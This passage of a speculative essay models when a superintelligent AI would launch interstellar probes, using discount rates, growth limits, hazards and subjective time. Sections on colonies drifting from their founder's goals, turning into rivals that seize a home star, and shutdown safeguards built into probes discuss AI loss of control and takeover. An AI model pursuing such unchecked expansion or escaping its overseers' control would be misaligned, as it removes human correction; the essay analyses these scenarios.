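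The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned the physics. If there is a 1% chance that some unknown law lets resources grow forever at 6% a year, that chance alone makes the expected value of the far future infinite for an AI with a discount rate of 5%. Carl Shulman, whom the post credits with raising such loopholes, wrote that they motivated him only to a limited degree because his concern for very large gains was bounded. An AI with unbounded concern for such gains might put all its resources into looking for the loophole, which would give it a reason to do physics and only incidentally a reason to settle stars.

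### Later probes cost less too

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considers whether expansion would stop once it had begun in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. He accepts that resources acquired in the far future have a present value close to zero, but points out that the same is true of the resources used to acquire them. A probe launched 100 million years from now will use resources that exist then, which the AI may have acquired only shortly before. The same discount factor applies to both the resources it uses and those it gains.

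Consider a colony that launches a probe t years after the first launch from home. It spends c and gains a star that yields F a year after a lag of T years. At the time of the first launch, the AI at home values this later voyage at

e^(−ρt) × [(F/ρ) × e^(−ρT) − c]

The part in square brackets is the value of the voyage when it launches, which does not depend on t. The factor in front can become extremely small but never negative, so if the first hop is worth making, every later hop with the same cost, return and lag is too.

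A hop of 10 light-years at half the speed of light, using the 20 kg fusion probe from Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, takes 20 years. Building the collectors takes another 31, so the lag is 51 years. To an AI that discounts at 5% a year, each new star is worth about 7 × 10¹⁶ times the launch energy. The 2,000th hop starts 20,000 light-years from home, about 102,000 years after the first. The AI at home gives both the launch energy and the return from that hop a weight of about 10⁻²²¹⁵, so it is practically indifferent to whether the hop happens. But the colony that makes the decision gets the same ratio of 7 × 10¹⁶ as the AI did for the first hop, so it launches.

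If every probe had to leave from home, an AI with a 5% discount rate would wait at most about 830 years, which at half the speed of light limits it to stars within 400 light-years. If colonies launch the probes instead, the frontier passes that distance after about 2,000 years and keeps going. The break-even discount rate for the whole expansion is the same as for one hop, which is 76% in this case.

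Ten light-years is a conservative assumption for the length of a hop. If stars are scattered at random, a chain of hops can continue indefinitely once each star has on average about 2.7 others within range. At the local density of stars, that requires a range of only five or six light-years.

The colonies do not have to launch many ships either. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) calculates that 1.1 to 1.2 ships per settled planet are enough to keep the frontier moving at a constant speed. The frontier moves more slowly than the ships because each settlement needs time to prepare the next launch. In this calculation, it advances 10 light-years every 51 years, about a fifth of the speed of light, and would cross the Galaxy in roughly half a million years.

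### When the returns have to go home

Distance need not matter to an AI deciding whether to keep expanding, even if it values only what reaches its home system. A colony 20,000 light-years away cannot deliver anything home in less than 20,000 years, but that delay applies whether the colony spends its energy on a probe or on research.

The journey home therefore delays both sides of the comparison equally, except for the last hop. A new star 10 light-years farther out adds 10 years to the signal's journey, so the lag rises from 51 to 61 years and the break-even rate falls from 76% to 64%. If the colonies instead send cargo at half the speed of light, the lag is 71 years and the break-even rate is 55%, provided little of the cargo is lost on the way.

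This only works if the colony already exists. The AI at home might refuse to spend resources on a colony 20,000 light-years away, yet still want, by its own standards, an existing colony there to expand. The AI at home spends its own resources only on the first self-replicating probe, so its impatience is most likely to prevent expansion before that probe exists. Bostrom notes that even a singleton, an agent with no rival able to challenge it, might not develop a technology if its discount rate was very high.

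*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) suggests that steep discounting may prevent projects as slow as interstellar travel, so that only patient civilisations act on the largest scales. This selection effect should be weak within a galaxy, because no one involved has to wait more than about fifty years for a return, even though filling the Galaxy takes half a million years.

### Where the chain can break

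Bostrom's reply assumes that the colonies share the goals of the AI that sent them. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) argues that slow travel and communication could leave settlements culturally isolated, which may limit the effort they put into long-term expansion. That paper is about living settlers, and copies of an AI might keep the same goals for longer. But if a colony's goals did change, it could stop or keep expanding for its own reasons, whatever the first AI's discount rate.

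A colony might also have a better use for its resources. For an AI with a discount rate of 5%, that use would have to be 7 × 10¹⁶ times as valuable as an ordinary use of the same energy, which is hard to imagine. At a rate of 70%, the next star is worth only about 19 times the energy needed to colonize it, and an urgent repair or a threat from a neighbour could easily matter more. Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may also find that others have already taken everything within reach.

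The chain also stops if the next star is too far away. Bostrom expects resources to grow unevenly for this reason: in spurts as the AI reaches new planetary systems, more smoothly as it fills the Galaxy's disc, and in spurts again as it moves from one galaxy to the next. A longer hop inside the disc lowers the break-even rate only somewhat, but hops could become thousands of times longer at the edge of the Galaxy.

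### The gap to Andromeda

The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. Armstrong and Sandberg found that sending a probe there would need little energy, but even at 99% of light speed the probe would take more than 2.5 million years to arrive.

If the AI sends a 5 kg probe with an antimatter rocket and gains the output of 100 billion Sun-like stars, the break-even discount rate is about 0.0028% a year. This assumes the whole galaxy is available on arrival. Colonies would need hundreds of thousands of years to fill it, and the AI would heavily discount the output of stars reached later. But the rate would still be 0.0026% if only one star in a thousand counted, and 0.0019% if the AI gained only a single star.

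Saving energy helps just as little. *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a LessWrong summary of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, mentions that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from them would cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000. For the voyage to Andromeda, a thousandfold saving would raise the break-even rate by less than 0.0003 percentage points.

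Stepping stones would make a much larger difference, and the gap may contain some. UC Santa Cruz (2023) reported that astronomers had found more than 200 RR Lyrae variable stars in the Milky Way's halo, the sparse cloud of stars around the disc. The most distant was over a million light-years away, almost half the distance to Andromeda. *The Next Generation Virgo Cluster Survey (NGVS). II* (2026) lists 180 such stars between about 65,000 and 980,000 light-years from the Galaxy's centre. Their density falls roughly as the fourth power of distance, with no sign of a sudden edge.

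Some of these candidates may not be stars. *Kinematics of Distant Milky Way Halo RR Lyrae Stars* (Feng, Guhathakurta and colleagues, 2025) confirmed 55 of them but found that ten others were quasars or blazars, the bright cores of distant galaxies. RR Lyrae stars are rare, and astronomers can see them at such distances only because they are bright. If they are there, many fainter stars should be too.

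If one in a thousand stars near the Sun belongs to the halo, and the halo thins out at the measured rate all the way from here, then stars a million light-years from the Milky Way's centre would be roughly 9,000 light-years apart. Andromeda also has a halo, so hops of around 10,000 light-years might be enough for the whole crossing. However, the survey measured that rate towards the Virgo cluster, and the halo could be thinner towards Andromeda.

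Such a halo would stop different AIs at different distances. With probes at 99% of light speed, an AI with a discount rate of 1% would be willing to wait about 3,400 years for a faint halo star. On the same assumptions, it would stop nearly 500,000 light-years from the Galaxy's centre, where the next star would be too far away.

### Confined to a star, a galaxy or neither

The table gives the break-even rates for a typical hop inside the disc, a hop between faint stars in the outer halo, and a non-stop voyage to Andromeda with the whole galaxy as the reward. The rates are for fusion rockets at up to half the speed of light and the antimatter rocket at 99%, with 31 years allowed for building.

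| Speed, as a share of light speed | Next star in the disc, 10 light-years | Next star in the outer halo, 10,000 light-years | Andromeda without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4% | 0.0056% | 0.00004% |
| 10% | 37% | 0.048% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 76% | 0.19% | 0.0015% |
| 99% | 88% | 0.35% | 0.0028% |

With probes at half the speed of light, an AI with a discount rate well above 76% stays at its own star, or at most settles an unusually close neighbouring star. The break-even rate for a star 4.2 light-years away is 97%. Between 0.19% and 76%, the AI can fill the disc of the Galaxy but cannot cross to Andromeda. Below 0.19%, it can probably reach Andromeda by moving from one halo star to the next, and below 0.0015% it can cross even if the gap is empty. Other galaxies may require an even lower rate. If the next one is 10 million light-years away with nothing in between, the rate must be below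 about 0.0007% even with probes at 99% of light speed.

A very wide range of discount rates would confine an AI to its galaxy. If its probes can reach a tenth of the speed of light, that range includes the 3% to 10% rates familiar from human investment. At 1% of light speed, an AI with a 3% rate could still fill the Galaxy, but one with a 10% rate might reach only Proxima Centauri and its two companions, Alpha Centauri A and B, because every other star would be too far away.

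## Home growth, risk and loss of control over colonies

Even a perfectly patient AI, with a pure discount rate of zero, may delay or decide against a launch because its resources grow faster at home, because it may lose what it sends, or because it doesn't trust a distant colony to share what it produces.

### Growth at home

An AI that can build factories and solar collectors at home has another use for the energy that a probe would take. If its energy supply grows at a continuous rate g, an investment of c becomes c × e^(gT) after T years, and a probe that pays B in year T has to beat that. The AI launches only if

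g < ln(B/c) / T

This is the break-even rule with the home growth rate g in place of the discount rate ρ. The higher of the two rates applies, not their sum. An AI whose ρ is below g reinvests what it can and compares the probe with growth at home, while one whose ρ is above g would rather use the energy now.

Fast growth seems to rule out interstellar voyages. If the AI's machines double every month, their growth rate g is 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 a year (830%). The break-even rate for a Sun-like star 4.2 light-years away is 97% at half the speed of light. Even a 10 kg probe that flew at 99% of the speed of light and could use the star's whole output on arrival would break even at about 780%.

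Forecast growth for the first fully automated factories is slower. Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth*, about economies run by artificial general intelligence, estimates roughly one doubling a year. *The industrial explosion* also starts from about one doubling a year, but argues that microscopic machines could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks. At one doubling a year, g is 69%. The nearest star would still be the better investment if reached at half the speed of light, but a star 100 light-years away would not, because its break-even rate is 20% at best.

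But no solar system can support such growth for long. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, put the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 1.73 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 2.2 billion (roughly 2³¹) times as much. An AI that starts with the Earth's share of sunlight would need the Sun's full output after 31 doublings. At one doubling a month, that takes two years and seven months. Even at 2.6% a year, the average growth of human energy use since 1850, Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that humanity would need the Sun's full output by about the year 3140.

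Monthly doubling is probably too fast for the later stages. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart, one square kilometre of panels becomes a complete shell of collectors in 31 years, which works out to a doubling every seven months. At either speed, growth at home ends within decades, after which g no longer affects the comparison.

### How long growth delays a launch

The rule above assumes that growth lasts as long as the payoff lag. Over forty years, monthly doubling would multiply an investment by about 10¹⁴⁴, but there is only enough sunlight to multiply it by 2.2 billion. This limit makes waiting much less attractive.

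A voyage that requires 5.5 × 10¹⁸ joules would use as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 32 seconds. If the AI launches at the start of its growth, it reinvests nothing for those 32 seconds, which delays everything it builds at home by the same amount. If it waits until it has captured all the Sun's output, it reaches the new star two years and seven months later. A perfectly patient AI would rather lose 32 seconds of the Sun's output than two and a half years of another star's, so it launches at once.

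It can be worth delaying the launch of a probe that needs more energy. If the probe needs energy c and the AI's yearly supply is E, a launch sets the AI's growth back by c/E years. While the supply grows at rate g, waiting reduces that setback by g × c/E years per year. A perfectly patient AI should wait until this rate falls below one, which happens when the probe needs less than 1/g years of its supply. With monthly doubling, 1/g is 44 days. Freitas's 500-ton replicator with a fusion rocket needs 1.5 × 10²⁸ joules, equal to 2,700 years of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that starts with all of that sunlight should let its industry grow for between 14 and 15 months and then launch.

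An impatient AI has more reason to wait, since growth at home brings returns sooner than the star does. For the cheaper probe and a 100-year delay before the star brings returns, an AI with a pure discount rate below about 12% should launch at once. Between 12% and 36%, it should wait, but no longer than the growth at home lasts. Above 36%, it would not launch even after that growth ends.

A similar limit applies to waiting for a faster probe. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared the fastest vehicles since the steam locomotive of 1804 and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years. If that trend continued, which Heller does not claim, a society whose best probe needed 100 years to reach a star would get there soonest by waiting 33 years and launching a faster one, which would arrive 55 years from now. Waiting no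 longer helps once the journey takes less than about 22 years, which is again one divided by the growth rate, in this case the growth rate of speed.

### Interest rates when resources run out

What return would the AI demand once its own solar system had no more to offer? Economists answer this with a rule that the mathematician Frank Ramsey derived in 1928, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains step by step:

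r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the minimum yearly return that justifies giving up a little consumption now for more later, and g is now the growth rate of consumption, meaning the energy the AI spends on what it values. η measures how quickly extra energy loses value as the AI gets richer. If η is 1, doubling the AI's consumption halves the value of one more joule. So even an AI with a ρ of zero demands a positive return as long as it expects to be richer later. The AI should save more if an investment offers more than r, and consume more if it offers less.

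While machines at home keep multiplying, technology determines the return, and the AI adjusts how much it saves. In the Encyclopedia's example, the return is 5% and η is 1, so an agent with a pure discount rate of 3% saves 40% of its output, and one with a rate of 0.1% saves 98%.

When growth stops, the causation runs the other way. Consumption can no longer rise, so ηg falls to zero and r falls to ρ. Gluzberg and Katz (2018) worked this out in *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* for an economy on Earth that grows exponentially at first, then levels off. In their formula, the average rate between the start and a much later year t is about ρ + η × ln(R)/t, where R is the factor by which consumption grows in total. For the AI above, R is 2.2 billion and ln(R) is 21.5. With an η of 1, growth adds about 21.5 percentage points to the average rate over a century but only 0.2 points over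 10,000 years.

Other stars make further growth possible, but the speed of light limits it. The volume within reach grows as t³, so its yearly growth rate is 3/t. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner calculated that a population growing at 2% a year could keep this up only to a distance of about 50 parsecs, or 160 light-years, where its frontier would have to move at the speed of light. Using more recent growth rates of about 1%, Mullan and Haqq-Misra put the limit at 70 to 100 parsecs. If consumption grows with territory, Ramsey's rule becomes

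r = ρ + 3η/t

With an η of 1, growth adds 3 percentage points after a century and 0.3 after a thousand years. Once the territory is wider than the Galaxy's disc is thick, it spreads in only two dimensions, so growth adds two-thirds as much as it would in three.

For an AI with a pure discount rate of 3%, impatience therefore matters more than growth after the first century. For a perfectly patient AI, r keeps falling, and ever slower projects become worthwhile. After about 70,000 years, r would fall below 0.0028%, the break-even rate for a non-stop voyage to Andromeda at 99% of the speed of light.

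### Hazard and expropriation

High interest rates can also be a sign of danger. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show that investors who expect AI to bring either rapid growth or human extinction would save less, which would raise real interest rates. But growth and extinction risk have different effects on an AI deciding whether to launch, because growth ends when the resources run out, while a hazard can last indefinitely and its rate adds to ρ.

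Suppose that the AI has a 2% chance each year of losing its investment, whether to an accident, a war or a government that seizes it. Even with a pure discount rate of zero, it should then accept a payoff lag of at most

(ln(F/c) − ln 0.02) / 0.02 ≈ 2,000 years

where F/c is again 2.2 × 10¹⁵, the yearly output of a Sun-like star divided by the launch energy. A yearly tax of 2% on everything the AI owns would have the same effect. If the AI also has a pure discount rate of 3%, the longest acceptable lag falls from 1,300 years to about 770.

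The collectors' value depends heavily on when the risk begins. If the flight is safe and the 2% risk starts only when the collectors switch on, they last fifty years on average. A perfectly patient AI would therefore value them at fifty years of the star's output, however long the flight takes. The table compares several risks for the same voyage.

| Risk to the investment | Break-even pure discount rate, with a lag of 100 years | Longest lag a perfectly patient AI accepts |
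|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | No limit |
| 2% a year from launch onwards | 34.3% | 2,000 years |
| 2% a year from arrival onwards | 36.3% | No limit |
| 99% chance of total loss on the way | 31.9% | No limit |

Spare probes can deal with dust and broken parts, because these destroy one probe at a time. They are no help against expropriation, since a new regime at home could cancel the AI's claim to every colony at once. (These figures treat the hazard as known. Uncertainty about it would lower the effective rate over long waits.)

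A base in a second solar system also lowers the risk of losing everything. If a solar system has a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average. If two such systems face independent risks, and each can rebuild the other in an average of 50 years, the average time until both are in ruins at once is 11,500 years. At an annual risk of 2%, the second system only raises the average from 50 years to 100, because the next disaster often happens before the rebuilding is done.

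Such protection is worth most to a patient AI. For one with a pure annual discount rate of 0.01%, removing a 0.1% annual hazard would make the future output of its home star 11 times as valuable. At a discount rate of 3%, the gain is only about 3%, but that is worth roughly a year of the Sun's output, far more than a probe needs. Even a fairly impatient AI could therefore justify a backup if it arrived soon enough.

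The AI might get some of this protection without leaving its home system. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) points out that a population living in many separate habitats around its own star has redundancy and can take material for repairs from nearby bodies. The AI would need another star only to survive disasters that could destroy the whole system. Neither separate habitats nor colonies at other stars would protect against a flaw that all copies of the AI share.

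### Whether the colony repays

A colony can survive and still be worth nothing to the AI that founded it. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* notes that settlers at another star would have no obligation to stay in contact, and that their ideas and technology could drift until the two sides came into conflict. That paper is about people, but similar worries about machines are older. According to *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, Frank Tipler warned that the program running a self-replicating probe might be intelligent enough to "go into business for itself".

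The simplest way to model loss of control is as a falling probability that the AI gets a return from the colony. If a loyal colony has a 1% chance each year of changing its goals, this adds 1% to ρ, just as a hazard does. A perfectly patient AI would then accept a lag of about 4,000 years, and the break-even rate at a lag of 100 years would fall by one percentage point. The risk of getting no return is by itself a weak reason to stay home, because the AI risks so little energy on the probe.

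The larger risk is that the colony becomes a rival. Suppose the colony either delivers the output of a second star or, with probability q, takes the home star at about the same time. If the AI values every joule equally, it should launch only if q is below one half. If an extra joule loses value as the AI gets richer, the limit is lower. With η = 1 and a rival that takes 99% of the AI's energy, q has to be below 13%.

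Discounting reduces the weight an AI gives this danger if it lies far in the future. Suppose an AI values every joule equally and has a pure discount rate of 3% a year. It would give an attack a century after the first expected payment only a twentieth of the weight of that payment, so it would launch even if q were 95%. A perfectly patient AI would launch only if q were below one half. Fear of future rivals could therefore keep a patient AI at home while an impatient one launches.

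The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no cautious civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutated probe might turn on its makers or consume the Galaxy. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* recounts an earlier proposal by Tipler to design the probes so that a faulty copy never starts working. A checksum, a short number computed from the whole program, might be enough to detect the fault. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of going unnoticed, so engineers can solve the problem of random copying errors.

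Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In*, also argue that error correction and redundant storage could preserve an AI's goals for a very long time. They treat goal drift, verifying loyalty and internal rebellion as further problems. Error correction protects the stored goals, but a colony that spends centuries learning about a new environment may interpret them differently.

Perfect copying can even make the problem worse. An exact copy is an ally if the AI wants as many mathematical proofs as possible, whoever finds them. But if the AI wants energy for itself, the copy will also want energy for itself and have no reason to send any home. Such an AI would have to give the colony a different goal from its own.

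### Agreements across light-years

An AI could also make it worthwhile for a colony with different goals to keep paying. Suppose that the home system sends designs worth b a year to the colony, which pays x a year in return, and that the home system stops sending them when the payments stop. News of a default takes d years to reach home, where d is the distance in light-years, and the last designs already on their way take another d years to arrive. The colony thus saves x from the first day but loses b only after 2d years. It keeps paying if

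x < b × e^(−2ρd)

where ρ is the colony's own pure discount rate. At 4.2 light-years, a colony with a rate of 3% would pay up to 78% of what the designs are worth to it, and one with a rate of 10% would pay up to 43%. At 100 light-years, the colony with the 3% rate would pay only a quarter of one per cent, while a colony with a rate of 0.1% would still pay 82%. Trade can hold distant colonies to an agreement only if they are patient.

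Human institutions have similar trouble over much shorter distances. Hanson's blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* notes that financial returns have long exceeded growth rates, and takes this as strong evidence that people discount the future directly. It also suggests that institutions have learned not to build up wealth that later managers could steal or waste. If so, some of the apparent impatience in markets is distrust of later managers, which an AI with more reliable successors would not share.

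### What a singleton can change

A singleton has no rivals at home who could tax it, rob it or start a war with it. If taxes, theft and war accounted for all of the 2% yearly loss, the 2,000-year limit on a perfectly patient AI's projects would disappear.

A singleton also keeps the full benefit of any probe it funds. If a colony instead traded its discoveries equally with 1,000 independent powers, each would receive a thousandth of the benefit and might leave the others to fund the probe. The break-even rate for a power that funded it alone would be up to 6.9/T lower, or 6.9 percentage points lower at a lag of 100 years.

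A singleton still faces accidents, though it can send spares and build shielding. It can't raise the limit that the Sun's output sets on growth at home, and being alone doesn't lower its pure discount rate.

Distance also limits its control. Ivliev imagines probes that each make only two or three successors, with the founding civilisation keeping the authority to shut any of them down. But suppose a colony 4.2 light-years away disobeys and builds machines that double every month. If the colony begins with as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, it could control its star's whole output after two years and seven months, more than a year before news of the first unauthorised machine reached home. An order to stop would take another 4.2 years to arrive.

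The singleton would have to build its safeguards into the probe before launch. For example, it could send machines that collect energy but can't redesign themselves, and that shut down unless they regularly receive a coded signal from home. Such machines would be less likely to become rivals but less useful as a backup, since they would shut down if the home system were lost.

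## Whose clock counts: fast thinking, pausing and time dilation

The delays so far have been in calendar years, but an AI might think much faster than people do. If it ran a million times faster, it would experience ten million years of thought during a probe's ten-year trip. If it also discounted the future by those subjective years, even the nearest star would seem extremely far away.

Physicists call time measured by how much a mind has thought, rather than by a clock, subjective time. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* traces the idea to Freeman Dyson, who used it to ask how much experience a living creature could fit into the far future. Suppose that an AI runs at s times calendar speed and discounts at a rate σ per subjective year. Each calendar year then contains s subjective years, so its pure discount rate by the calendar is

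ρ = s × σ

The break-even rates calculated earlier still apply. For a star that starts to yield returns after ten years, the break-even rate was 341% a year, so an AI with a σ of 1% would launch only if it ran at less than 341 times calendar speed.

| Payoff lag | Highest speed at which an AI with a σ of 1% launches | Highest speed with a σ of 0.01% | Highest σ at which an AI running a million times faster launches |
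|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 341 times | 34,100 times | 0.00034% |
| 100 years | 36 times | 3,600 times | 0.000036% |
| 1,000 years | 3.9 times | 390 times | 0.0000039% |

For an AI that runs at a million times calendar speed with a σ of 1%, a good that arrives in ten years has a weight of e^(−100,000), or about 10^(−43,429), which is too small for any physical payoff to offset. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* gives about 10¹¹⁵ steps as its largest estimate of what all the matter in a supercluster of galaxies could ever compute, and the AI would not give up one step today to have all of them in ten years.

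### The 1996 exchange

The argument comes from a discussion on the extropians mailing list in September 1996. Dan Clemmensen suggested that a superintelligence might use up its own star system and then stop. Any mass it sent away could have gone into a bigger computer at home, and the return would be an "incredibly large number of computational cycles" away. It might even turn itself into a neutron star, because a smaller computer has shorter signalling delays. Two weeks later, Clemmensen argued that a superintelligence thinks so fast that anything from outside its system would arrive too late to be useful.

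Hanson replied that there was no reason to think computer hardware determined a natural discount rate. This seems right, since a fast computer can run a program that gives every year the same weight.

Clemmensen then recast the argument as one about opportunity cost, since the probe's mass could do so much computing at home. But this version no longer depends on speed, because faster hardware multiplies what the probe's ten kilograms could compute at home and what a second star's worth of machinery could compute by the same factor. Ten kilograms is about 3 × 10⁻²³ of the mass of Mercury, so the AI would give up almost nothing by sending the probe.

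The next day Hanson answered that an AI could not work out everything at home, because some answers depend on information it doesn't have. Hanson added that a proof of a minimum discount rate for all computers would be well worth publishing, but that Clemmensen was far from having one.

Bostrom argued that the argument from opportunity cost works only if a slight loss of resources would greatly reduce an AI's useful computation while a slight gain would barely increase it. This would have to be true at every level of resources, because different AIs start with different amounts and each new star adds many more. Bostrom doubted that this could hold when the investment was so small and the gains might last for billions of years.

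The participants also disagreed about how many AIs would have to be impatient. Clemmensen imagined one superintelligence per star system, all reaching the same conclusion about star travel. Hanson objected that something would have to make them all give almost no weight to long-term returns, and that evolution selects for the opposite. Without such a force, Hanson expected motives across the universe to be diverse. Partial agreement would explain very little. Hanson calculated that if one star system in ten wanted to see the distant universe up close, a filter of ten to the twentieth power would remain to be explained.

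By then Clemmensen had written that the "computational discount rate" was only an example of a reason that might apply to every superintelligence, not a real prediction.

Another problem with Clemmensen's scenario is that an AI this impatient would not use up its own star system either. At a million times calendar speed and a σ of 1%, it would value its home star's entire future at 53 minutes of output. It would invest in new machines only if they doubled in number at least every 36 minutes, so it would not dismantle Mercury to build them.

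A slower AI might fill its own system and then stop, as Clemmensen described, but only within a narrow range of speeds. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Reaching the nearest star at half the speed of light and doing the same there takes 39 years. If both projects need the same energy to start, an AI with a σ of 1% would begin the first at any speed below about 123 times calendar speed, and the second at any speed below about 97 times. It would stop after filling its own system only if its speed fell between those two limits.

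### Growing inwards

Jacob Cannell developed a similar idea around 2011 in a LessWrong post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*. For a mind running a million times faster than a brain, a subjective year passes every thirty seconds, and light seems to move at 300 metres per second, about as fast as a jetliner. Cannell concludes that civilisations will grow inwards, towards smaller and faster computers, and that the faster they run, the more they give up by going to the stars.

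When a reader objected that minds living a million times longer should also be more patient, Cannell replied that the case was economic and did not really depend on speed. A population of AIs could double every few years or faster by improving its computers, whereas doubling once by settling another star would take a century or more.

This depends on improvements at home continuing indefinitely. Another reader expected that, at such speeds, they would run out within a few calendar years. Cannell saw no reason for exponential growth to ever stop, and speculated that distant descendants might create new universes.

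Known physics does set a limit, at least for ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat (Landauer's limit), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) gives this minimum as 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules for a computer at 10 degrees above absolute zero (10 K), a thirtieth of its value at room temperature. With all of the Sun's output, a computer that cold could erase about 4 × 10⁴⁸ bits a second. An AI that began with one erasure a second and doubled that rate every year would reach this limit in 161 years. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing intermediate results, could do more computing with the same energy, but correcting errors still requires some erasure.

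Once growth at home slows, even an inward-looking civilisation has a use for other stars. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson argues that "navel-gazing virtual reality addicts" would probably still want more mass and energy to build better computers, and would want to spread out in case of local disasters.

Cannell also predicts that slow communication would split a fast civilisation into many separate cultures and make a singleton unlikely. That weakens the case for staying home, because every culture would have to stay. Several readers of his post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, made this objection, and one pointed out that a single dissenting agent would be enough to start expansion.

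Another reader suggested that a machine's natural discount rate should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can plan, not on how fast it thinks. Thinking speed doesn't affect the chance of an asteroid strike in a given calendar year, but changes of mind and internal conflicts may happen in subjective time. Suppose an AI has a 0.1% chance per subjective year of abandoning its present goals. At a million times calendar speed, its goals would last less than nine calendar hours on average, so it could not expect to still want the star when the probe arrived. This seems a better reason than impatience for a fast AI to ignore distant returns, since it applies even if σ is zero.

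### Slowing down or pausing

An AI does not have to run at full speed while it waits. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, in which Sandberg, Armstrong and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković discuss very patient civilisations, points out that software can change its clock speed or hibernate. If the AI discounts by its own clock, only the time it experiences reduces the value of a later good.

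With a σ of 1%, an AI that normally runs a million times faster than the calendar could slow to 97 times and find the nearest star just worth the wait. It would do better to stop altogether. Let F be the yearly output of its home star, and suppose that the new star is equally bright and starts to pay after T years. Leaving out the small cost of the probe, the two options are worth

awake: F/ρ + (F/ρ) × e^(−ρT)

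paused: 2F/ρ

When ρ is very high, the second term for the AI that stays awake is practically zero, so pausing doubles the value of its future. The length of the flight makes no difference if nothing goes wrong while the AI is off, so an AI that seemed too impatient to wait ten years can wait ten thousand.

The AI might then pause again for a third star, and a fourth. Sandberg and colleagues mention a similar "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which an agent always gains by putting off its consumption and so never consumes anything. In practice the number of pauses would be limited, because the AI can reach only so many stars and each pause carries a risk that it never wakes up.

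Pausing doesn't help an AI that discounts by calendar time. The new star's output still arrives T years later and has the same low weight, and the AI misses everything it could have done in the meantime. So pausing counters the argument from fast thinking, which depends on subjective discounting, but doesn't change the earlier break-even rates.

The distinction concerns when a good arrives, not how good it is. *The subject in subjective time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends counting wellbeing in subjective time, so that a sped-up mind has more wellbeing per calendar year. An AI could accept this without discounting the future at all. It would then value both its home star and the new one more highly, because either could support more subjective years of life.

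### What a pause costs

For an AI that discounts by its own clock, a pause mostly postpones activity. The home star keeps shining during the pause, and automatic collectors could store some of its energy. Even if all the light were wasted, 39 years is a tiny part of the star's remaining life. An AI that could convert matter into energy would lose even less. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime.

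The loss is greater if the AI cares about things that won't wait, because it can't trade, answer messages or influence events while it is off. Sandberg and colleagues expect an old civilisation to have "seen it all" and to miss little, but a young AI would be less likely to have done so.

The greater cost is the danger from rivals and accidents, which do follow the calendar. If the AI faces a yearly hazard h while paused, the two stars are worth 2F/ρ × e^(−hT), and pausing is better than staying awake only if

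h < ln(2) / T

For the 39-year voyage, the hazard must be below about 1.8% a year. A longer pause can justify a higher annual hazard if self-replicating probes reach more stars. In the earlier example, the frontier advanced 10 light-years every 51 years, so it would enclose about 136 stars after 102 years. The AI could then accept a hazard of up to 4.8% a year.

A rival that stayed awake would have a large advantage. Thinking at a million times calendar speed, it would have 39 million subjective years to plan an attack during the voyage. Machines that doubled every month could take over a solar system in under three years.

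The AI could leave part of itself awake as a guard. Sandberg and colleagues propose autonomous systems that watch over the territory, stop invaders and prevent parts of the sleeping civilisation from starting early. A guard that ran at human speed with a σ of 1% would discount a return after 39 years by only about a third. A simpler guard would need no discount function. But any guard able to deal with an intelligent rival would control the AI's resources for decades, so the AI would have to trust it about as much as it would have to trust a distant colony.

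Something also has to wake the AI. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, argues that any alarm clock uses energy and must eventually fail, and that the sleeper then never wakes unless someone repairs the clock. They were considering hibernation that continues forever, and for a pause of decades or centuries, several independent clocks should be enough.

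If the AI has many parts with different discount functions, they must all agree to the pause, or the ones that stay awake could use up the resources the others are saving. Sandberg and colleagues therefore assume a civilisation that has solved its coordination problems. A singleton could meet that condition more easily than the divided civilisation Cannell expects.

### Waiting for a colder universe

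Sandberg and colleagues use pausing to explain differently why we see no sign of other civilisations. Advanced civilisations may have already expanded and then gone to sleep until the universe gets colder. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer.

The reason for waiting is that Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at 2.7 K today. As the universe expands, that temperature will fall to a final value of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this estimate, converting the Earth's mass to energy in the far future could power more computation than converting all the mass in the observable universe would today.

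Such a civilisation would still expand early, because latecomers might take the matter it wanted and because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Afterwards it would use little energy and be hard to see. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for signs that someone is preventing galaxies from losing matter.

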